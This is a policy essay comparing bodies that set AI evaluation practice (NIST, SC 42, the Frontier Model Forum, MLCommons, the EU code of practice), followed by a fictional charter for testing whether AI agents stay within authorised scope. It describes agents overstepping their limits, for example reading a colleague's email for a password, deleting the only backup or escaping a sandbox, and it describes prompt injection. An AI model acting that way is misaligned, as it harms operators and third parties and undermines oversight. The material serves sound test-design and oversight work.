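Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and although more money would let the centre run more tests, those tests wouldn't help the public much if the results stayed private.

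A law could protect the centre from some of this. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the bill's supporters may have to start again with different committee chairs.

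### Guidance that anyone can comment on

NIST and CAISI have continued to publish guidance on testing. In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August NIST released another draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments from several tests, intended to replace reliance on a single test for everyone.

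The two drafts are for different users. A bank that wants to know whether a chatbot will mishandle complaints needs a test of its own, and the TEVV-Athlon framework should help it design one. But if every organisation builds its own test, nobody can compare the results, and a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to run the same test on every developer's model.

NIST also runs its own tests. In July it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will grade models in selected areas using data exclusive to the programme, according to Alexandra Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If NIST keeps those data private, developers can't train models on them. Training on test data helped to ruin SWE-bench Verified.

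The centre's work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is even more loosely organised. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 with help from another part of NIST and the National Science Foundation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, to support open-source protocols for agents, and to fund research on security and identity. The initiative has no published end date or member list, because it isn't a group people can join. People contribute by answering requests for information, commenting on papers and attending listening sessions, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The results are voluntary guidelines that industry groups may use in writing standards.

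This approach makes it easy to take part, since a charity can send one good comment and go back to its other work. NIST can also gather a lot of people quickly. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society attended its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But commenters don't vote, have no say over which questions the agency asks, and aren't present when staff decide what to do with the comments.

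### NIST's consortium

Organisations that wanted a closer role could apply to the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It began work in January 2024 and grew from about 200 organisations to more than 280. In the founding notice, NIST said it would accept applications continuously until it had finished choosing participants. By November 2025, it had closed the consortium to new applicants.

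The group reopened on 29 May 2026 under its present name, from which NIST dropped "safety". NIST also gave it a broader task that includes promoting the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. This is a fair way to change a group's purpose because an organisation that joined to work on safety can look at the new terms and leave. It also spares NIST from recruiting 280 organisations again.

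NIST admits new members to its AI Consortium on a "first-come, first-served" basis, which does nothing to balance the membership. This matters little while NIST keeps accepting applications, and its *AI Consortium FAQs* gives no deadline. If NIST closes the list again, the organisations that get in will tend to be those with staff who read the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its notices.

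Organisations, including foreign ones, can join the NIST group, but individuals can't. NIST vets every applicant. Members sign a research agreement that must name everyone who contributes, including people who help informally or briefly. New team members can't contribute until NIST signs an amendment. A university would have to complete the same paperwork for a statistician who spends an afternoon looking at one method as a company would for a new full-time engineer.

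The agreement also limits what members may say in public. They can repost NIST's own announcements and use one approved statement about the consortium, which makes clear that NIST doesn't endorse any product. Members who want to publish an opinion article have to send NIST the text for clearance. Some of this is justified, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a sign that its products are safe. But a ban on claims of endorsement would have prevented that, and the broader rule makes it harder for a member who lost an argument within the consortium to explain the dispute to outsiders.

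Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves either. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST has at least named the six task groups that will do the work:

- a first draft of a standard on testing and evaluation
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for a NIST programme called ARIA
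- gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
- weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, with the intelligence agencies' research arm
- templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests
- chemical and biological security

The consortium has no published end date, and NIST says its work may broaden, so it is closer to a permanent committee than to a task force. Some of its groups, however, have tasks they could finish. The first group has the clearest task, which is to produce a "zero draft", a text that a public agency writes before handing it to a standards body. In 2025, NIST released an outline designed to fit with ISO and IEC standards on AI testing, and comments on it became part of the public record. Readers can therefore see who asked for what until the handover. After that, the text enters a process led by the private sector, subject to any confidentiality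 rules the receiving body has.

### SC 42's group on testing

SC 42's Joint Working Group 2 is the natural place in ISO and IEC for a text on testing. The group is responsible for the ISO/IEC TS 42119 series of documents. ETUC reported in November 2025 that an overview of AI testing and a part on verification and validation were close to publication. Two more parts were still in development, one on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and one on the quality of systems that produce text in reply to text prompts.

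A technical specification (TS) is a document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or when there isn't enough support for a full international standard. It suits red teaming well. It can specify how to choose testers, how long they should have, what access they need and how to report what they find. Any list of attacks would go out of date, because developers will fix the ones listed and attackers will find others.

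SC 42's usual rules determine who may join the group, what it works on and when it closes. The group's drafts are confidential, and anyone who wants details has to ask their national body. The group is unlikely to close soon, since in late 2025 it had another project planned on assessing the processes that organisations use to develop and run AI.

SC 42 also works on more specialised methods. According to ETUC, by December 2025 it had one draft on measuring the results of language-processing systems and another on statistical tests of how well neural networks cope with changed inputs. These documents describe how a laboratory can design a test or choose a measure. Unlike SWE-bench, they don't include the test problems, which someone else has to write.

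### Companies and governments in groups of their own

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 to support safety research and identify good practice for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop and deploy such models can join, and members set the agenda. The forum publishes technical reports and guidance, which nobody is obliged to follow. Its founding announcement gave no end date.

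A small group like this benefits from members who have run the tests that others are writing about, and who may tell five competitors about a worrying result they would never put in a public comment. But the companies that write the forum's advice will also have their own models tested. They might honestly agree that a test costs too much for what it reveals, and a regulator could not easily tell whether they had reached that view for engineering or commercial reasons. The forum's papers are best treated as evidence from experienced practitioners, which another body should check before turning it into rules.

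MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that began by benchmarking the speed of machine-learning hardware and software. In 2023 it set up a working group on AI safety that included companies, academics and civil society. In December 2024 the group released AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how they respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and suicide. The first version had about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons made half of them public so developers could practise, and kept the other half hidden for official tests.

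This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for a security test, with public rules and private problems. It also gives the test an owner, which SWE-bench lacked in practice. The weakness is that a consortium funded by its members depends on money from companies whose products it grades, so it needs rules that stop them from influencing the hidden prompts or the scoring.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Like its American member, the network later dropped "safety" from its name. Its members are government institutes or offices, so companies and charities can't join. The members decide together what the network works on, and it has no published end date.

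The network's most useful product so far may be its joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on how often it made up facts not in a given text, and on its use of several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. The institutes ran these mainly to improve their methods. If two institutes get different results from the same test of the same model, they can compare settings and find out why. They would learn much less if each wrote its own test and published only a score. But the network can't require developers to have their models tested, and each government decides what to do with the findings.

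### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act created a different kind of group, with a limited time to deliver one main product. The Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and required the Commission's AI Office to arrange for a code of practice explaining how to meet them. The legal deadline for the code was 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply.

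The AI Office invited anyone with a relevant interest to apply, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. They first met on 30 September 2024. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing risks, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and other researchers, to lead the groups.

The chairs wrote the text, published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and issued the final code on 10 July 2025. It was ten weeks late, which left companies just over three weeks to study it before the duties applied. Still, the whole process took a little over nine months. By comparison, JTC 21 began work in 2021 and had no standard with legal effect until October 2026.

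The comparison favours the code, because a code doesn't have to meet the same drafting requirements as a harmonised standard. The code also has a weaker legal effect. A company can use it to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard appears, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The main reason for the speed, though, was probably the decision rule. Anyone could join the discussion and comment, but participants had no vote, so 13 people could settle a dispute by writing the next draft. The war of attrition described earlier can't last long when a dispute can end without either side giving in.

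#### Access for the providers

The invitation was open, but not everyone had the same access to the chairs. The Commission arranged separate workshops where model providers met the chairs and vice-chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that these workshops gave the largest AI companies privileged access, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings where they could vote for questions they wanted the chairs to answer.

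The Commission said it held the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to providers. That was a good reason to consult them, since the chairs needed to know whether a company could do what a draft required, but a weaker reason to consult them separately. People who study model risks, or whose work the models are trained on, could have told the chairs when a provider's claim about cost or feasibility was wrong. The Commission would have lost very little by letting a few of these people attend.

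The drafts alone don't show how much the access changed the text. A requirement may have become weaker between drafts because a provider lobbied against it, or because the chairs decided it wouldn't work. A table of the main changes, with the comments that led to each, would have helped.

#### Who looks after the code

The chairs' job ended when they delivered the final text. The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging reviews and updates of the code, especially as standards emerge. The Office also chairs a task force of companies that have signed the code. The wide group that commented on the drafts has no similar role. Signatories can object to an awkward requirement at regular meetings, but a researcher who thinks it is too weak has to write to the Office.

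The AI Office could fix this without bringing back all 1,000 participants. It could publish any proposed change, take comments for a month or two, and appoint independent chairs again if the change is large.

### The groups compared

| Group | Created by | End date | Who may take part | Who sets the agenda | What happens to its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US Commerce Secretary, 2025 | None given | Government staff, and companies by voluntary agreement | The US administration | Voluntary guidance; it has stopped publishing test reports |
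| NIST AI Consortium | NIST, 2023 | None given | Organisations that pass NIST's checks and sign an agreement | NIST | Methods, templates and a draft for standards bodies |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | CAISI, 2026 | None given | No membership; people send comments or attend sessions | CAISI and NIST | Voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, 2024 | None given | Government institutes and offices | Its members jointly | Shared methods and reports on joint tests |
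| Frontier Model Forum | Four AI companies, 2023 | None given | Companies that develop and deploy the most capable models | Member companies | Voluntary guidance |
| MLCommons' safety group | MLCommons, 2023 | None given | Companies, academics and civil society | MLCommons and the group | A benchmark with published grades |
| SC 42 Joint Working Group 2 | ISO and IEC committees | None, but normally closes six months after its last project | Experts from national bodies and liaison organisations | Proposers and national votes | ISO/IEC technical specifications |
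| EU code of practice | The AI Office, under the AI Act, 2024 | Due 2 May 2025, finished 10 July 2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants, through an open call | The AI Act, the AI Office and the chairs | Companies may sign it; the AI Office handles updates |

### Audits in search of a standard

In 2026 AI companies began promising to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ABC News reports that as of November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

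Two of those companies had already gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator may see an early model or an internal incident report that a visiting auditor would miss. Besides access, an audit needs someone to decide what the evaluator looks for, what counts as a failure and who hears about it.

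Without agreed criteria, the public learns very little from a company's promise of an external audit. One auditor might check whether a developer followed its own safety policy and find that it did, while another tests the same developer's model and finds that it can break into a well-defended network. Both audits would be honest, but the company could publish only the first.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it also means that a shortage of them weakens the duty. The code describes what a qualified evaluator needs to know and lets the company choose one.

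In the United States, the nearest thing to official criteria may be ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published them on 16 October 2026 with CAISSI's help. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include using independent external auditors and starting a training run only after a structured assessment of its risks.

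The document also defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so gets round the limits its operator has set. This is a useful start, since participants in NIST's May workshop had asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents. But the definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, a hidden instruction that an attacker places in something the agent reads. If a company had 20 serious events in a year and prompt injections caused 12 of them, an auditor using this definition would report eight control incidents. That count is fine for measuring how often agents go wrong on their own, but a hospital whose records an agent had leaked would want to know about all 20 events.

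ISO and IEC's work on auditors does not yet settle what counts as a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These bodies check how a company organises its work. ISO/IEC 42007 will give general guidance to anyone setting up a certification scheme for AI systems. SC 42 is writing it with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, and a consultation on an early draft closed on 29 January 2026. People who follow the guidance would still need to choose their own tests and pass marks.

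*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding to make them more independent of the companies they assess.

This would address a real weakness, since an auditor who needs a developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient. But accreditation requires criteria, and a clearinghouse that opened tomorrow would have to borrow them or write its own. It should borrow where it can, since NIST's guides and SC 42's documents already cover much of how to plan and report a test. Someone still needs to write a short list of capabilities that every auditor must test for, with a pass mark for each, and it shouldn't be the companies that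 signed the accord.

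## A worked charter for an AI evaluation group

In this fictional example, the AI institutes of three governments want a shared protocol for testing whether AI agents stay within their authorised scope, meaning the task and limits their operator has set. If someone asks an agent to fix a program and it reads a colleague's email to find a password, it has left its scope, even if it then fixes the program.

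The real group closest to the invented one is Task Group 8 of the NIST AI Consortium, which covers AI agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. NIST planned it as a place for organisations that develop and test agents to discuss incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the group's members later commented on the federal practices published in October 2026. The invented group has the narrower job of writing a test that two laboratories can run in the same way.

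The institutes can name the document that would complete the work, so they choose a time-limited task force. A national standards body agrees to host the group and own the protocol, and a public testing laboratory agrees to keep the test problems. Both commit a budget before anyone joins, because a test is hard to retire when nobody is clearly in charge of it, as SWE-bench showed.

### What the group will write

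The sponsors can start from the definition of a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Such an incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent could make an unauthorised payment or contact an outsider. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The protocol should count near-misses too, because if a laboratory's security blocks every forbidden action, a count of completed actions will be zero however badly the agent behaved.

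The federal definition covers "implicit" limits as well as written ones, and the implicit ones are harder to test. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space probably doesn't think to forbid it from deleting the only backup. Under the charter, the group would therefore score written and unwritten limits separately. Several people would judge each unwritten limit in advance, and the group would drop any problem on which they disagreed. It would also report actions caused by prompt injection separately, since the federal definition excludes them.

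The charter also requires a minimum number of runs, because an agent that rarely breaks its limits can look safe in a short test. If an agent does so in one run out of 100 on average, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is:

0.99^*n*

That is 37 percent after 100 runs and 5 percent after 300.

To keep the work manageable, the group will not write a general severity scale, which the three agencies have left for future work. It also will not test agents against other people's live systems, because the test deliberately gives agents chances to misbehave and has to run where misbehaviour can't hurt anyone.

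### Seats and votes

The group's seats can follow a simple model from SERI, which writes standards for electronics recycling. SERI requires at least three interest categories: the organisations a standard covers, their customers, and a third for regulators, the public interest and others. In this group, the categories would be agent developers, companies that use agents, and a mix of public authorities, researchers and civil society.

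Suppose the group has 24 seats and no category may hold more than a third of them, a limit that ANSI, the American standards organisation, has traditionally applied to some kinds of standard. Each category can then have up to eight seats. If adopting the protocol requires two-thirds of the seats, 16 members must vote for it and nine can block it. With a simple majority, 13 members could adopt it and 12 could block it.

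| Seats held by one category | Two-thirds: adopt alone? | Two-thirds: block alone? | Simple majority: adopt alone? | Simple majority: block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | No | No | No |
| 9 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 13 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A category of eight can't decide anything alone, but it can block the protocol with one more member's vote, and two full categories can adopt it against the third. Developers and their customers could therefore pass a lenient test that every other member opposed. Some customers would want a strict test, but others depend on the developers for their products.

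The sponsors can reduce this risk by using four categories of six. The fourth would represent organisations whose systems an agent might damage, such as a hospital that has never bought one. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices leave such victims exposed. The practices do call for developers to set up channels for reports from affected outsiders, but they mainly address the organisations that train or test agents. A hospital with a seat could say what information it would need after an incident.

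With four categories of six members, two allied categories have 12 votes, which is enough to block a decision but four short of the number needed to adopt one. However, the sponsors have to recruit from one more category. Adding many more categories would be a mistake. ENR reports that two American committees on building energy codes will each have around 30 to 40 members from nine interest categories, with regulators making up a third. In a group of 24, that would give regulators eight seats and each of the other categories two.

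The sponsors must also decide whether the two-thirds refers to seats or to votes cast. Suppose six members miss the vote. If the rule counts votes cast, 12 of the 18 present can carry the vote and seven can block it, so a category with six members needs only one ally to block. If it counts seats, 16 of the 18 must agree and any three can block. The charter counts seats, but keeps the ballot open online for three weeks and lets each member name a substitute from the same category.

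The limit on each category has to apply to the people who write the text, because a limit on the parent body alone could leave one industry in control of a particular document. AARST, which writes standards on radon in buildings, applies its one-third limit to the committee responsible for each standard (AARST, 2026). It also discloses members' affiliations and sponsors to anyone who asks. The example charter goes further and requires that they be published. It also allows only one seat per employer, counting subsidiaries as the same employer.

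### An 18-month calendar

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The sponsors issue an open call, assign interest categories and appoint members |
| 3 | The group holds its first meeting |
| 4 | Members agree on a list of the behaviours the protocol will cover |
| 7 | The group finishes its first complete draft |
| 9 | Outside reviewers examine the draft, and the laboratory starts writing problems |
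| 10 | Members vote on whether the draft is fit for provisional use |
| 11–12 | The public comments while two laboratories try out the draft |
| 13–14 | The group answers the comments and revises the text |
| 15 | Members vote on the final text |
| 16 | If the vote failed, the sponsors choose what to do next |
| 17 | The group hands over its files, or holds a second vote |
| 18 | The host publishes the protocol and closes the group |

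The month 4 milestone should expose any disagreement over scope early, which aipref's charter failed to do. The month 9 review comes at the stage when Gersick's teams were most willing to change their approach. The reviewers can advise the sponsors to continue the group, narrow its task or close it. The two-month comment period is about as long as the one NIST allowed for its TEVV-Athlon draft, which it released on 4 August 2026 and, according to ANSI, opened for comment until 6 October.

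If the final vote fails, each opponent has to name the clause they object to and the change that would win their vote. When only a few clauses are in dispute, the sponsors can order a second vote in month 17. If that fails too, the host publishes the month 10 draft as a provisional protocol that expires after a year, provided the draft won 16 votes at the time. If it did not, the host publishes the latest draft and the objections to it as a record, without recommending that anyone use it.

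This fallback gives some members a reason to vote no, because anyone who prefers the month 10 draft can get it by blocking the final one. The month 10 draft will also lack any changes made in response to public comments. But at least 16 members will have accepted it, including some from three or more categories, and the expiry date limits the damage if it is poor.

Only the three institutes acting together may extend the group's term, and only once, by up to six months. Any further extension needs a new charter. The institutes decide in month 16, after the outside reviewers have reported. The chair's application must explain the delay and what work remains. It must also show that the two laboratories got similar results when they tested the same agent, and that at least two developers intend to submit their agents. W3C kept extending its Do Not Track group for years without that kind of evidence.

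After the group closes, a named person at the standards body maintains the protocol and can suspend any part that someone has shown how to cheat. The laboratory replaces the problems every six months, or sooner if they leak.

### Keeping some of the test secret

Publishing the live problems would spoil the test, as with the security test described earlier. Some of the problems may also contain a working method for escaping the limits placed on an agent.

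One solution is to hide the problems but open the test to all developers, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, anyone who accepts the rules can take part, NIST protects the data as controlled information, and the results are public. However, outsiders have to trust that the problems are sound. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its hidden tests, which an outsider could not do here.

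A closed panel of experts could check the problems instead. GlobalPlatform, an industry body for chip and device security, has such a panel for studying attacks on products. Any member organisation can join, but may send no more than two people, who need suitable expertise and must sign a confidentiality agreement (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). The panel advises test laboratories, which must still reach their own conclusions.

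The industry whose products such a panel studies can end up controlling it. An expert subgroup called JHAS helped develop Europe's method for rating attacks on smartcards. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes it as industry-led and lists a director from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, though its members also include certification bodies and laboratories. The method is public, and ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains how an evaluator scores the time, expertise and equipment an attack needs. If the developer and the laboratory disagree about a score, the certification body decides.

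The sponsors could also give the material to an outside body that decides who may see what. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the company did this with sensitive data and software from a biology project, and endowed the body, IBBIS, to run the arrangement in perpetuity. An endowment protects access from budget cuts, but it is expensive for problems that last six months.

The example charter uses hidden problems and a panel of five: two people from the laboratory and three group members who have no ties to developers. When the laboratory retires a set of problems, it publishes all but the dangerous ones so that outsiders can eventually check them. Commenters also need a private channel for hazardous details, such as a new way to escape a sandbox, because a public consultation may not keep them confidential. NIST, for example, warns that it may have to release any comment on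 its drafts under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Finding experts without ties to developers

Many of the people who know most about testing agents work for the companies that build them, and others depend on those companies for grants or access to models. Excluding everyone with such ties would reduce the group's technical knowledge, as the Commission argued about JTC 21, and might leave seats empty. If the sponsors accept anyone who discloses such ties, they will fill the seats more easily, but the members may overlook the same problems.

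They can also recruit people who test payment systems or medical devices. These people know how to design a test that a manufacturer can't easily game, but they would need time to learn about agents. Former employees of developers are another option. Requiring them to have left at least a year ago and to hold no shares would reduce the conflict of interest, but their knowledge would be somewhat older.

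The charter reserves the six developer seats for people with current knowledge. Anyone with income from a developer is barred from the six public-interest seats and the panel of five. The sponsors may not give an unfilled public-interest seat to a developer.

Independent members also need to be paid. ANSI does not require American standards developers to fund consumer members, but some do, and ANSI has a fund to help (ANSI, 2025). One day a week from month 3 to month 17 is about 65 days. At €300 a day, this costs €19,500 per member, or €234,000 for all 12 members in the public-interest and affected-organisation categories. Security specialists may charge twice as much. The sponsors should find this money before they issue the call for members, or reduce the size of the group.

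### How the charter changes with the assumptions

Suppose a law requires the protocol within 12 months. The group could omit from the first edition any limits it had not yet written, finish a draft by month 5 and vote in month 10. If the vote failed, independent chairs would settle the text, as they did for the EU's code of practice. Members who lost would have less reason to accept the result.

The plan also depends on whether the law requires official approval before the protocol counts as finished. According to the smartcard method's document history, a version went in June 2023 to the group of national authorities that had to endorse it. Their comments led to a revised version in August, which the European Commission adopted on 31 January 2024. If this protocol needed a similar seven months for official approval, the evaluation group would have only five months to write it and vote. The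 sponsors should then ask for a later date or start from an existing text.

If the legal deadline goes away but agents change faster than expected, a shorter term would not help much. For example, operators might run hundreds of agents together, and a protocol written for single agents would miss violations that the agents commit jointly. After testing agent hijacking, CAISI concluded that shared evaluation frameworks need continuous improvement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. The charter would let the laboratory change the problems and the test environment within 30 days, while the definitions and reporting rules stayed fixed. Because this gives the laboratory more power over the scores, it should run the old and new problems on the same agents and publish both results, so that readers don't mistake a harder test for a worse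 agent.

If the protocol itself needs revising every year, the sponsors should set up a permanent committee instead of a task force, because an 18-month group would still be working on the first edition when the second was due. The committee should have the same 24 seats and three-year terms, and replace two members of each category every year. Each revision would be a separate project with a 12-month limit. Paying the same 12 members for 45 days a year would cost €162,000 annually with no end date, so the sponsors would need a regular source of income.

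### Warning signs

The host should publish enough information for outsiders to notice the following problems.

- The group has moved the same milestone twice. The first delay may have an ordinary cause, but a second should bring the outside review forward, even if month 9 is some way off.
- One employer's staff have written more than half of the current text. They may simply have been the only volunteers. The chair should still ask someone from another category to redraft the most disputed clauses.
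- Members whom nobody pays to attend are dropping out. If a category's six members filled 15 of 18 possible places over the first three meetings and nine of 18 over the latest three, while developers' attendance held steady, the sponsors should ask the absent members why.
- The laboratory is still using a set of problems after its expiry date.
- The sponsors have extended the group's term without a review. Outsiders can check this by comparing the date of the extension with the date of the reviewers' report.
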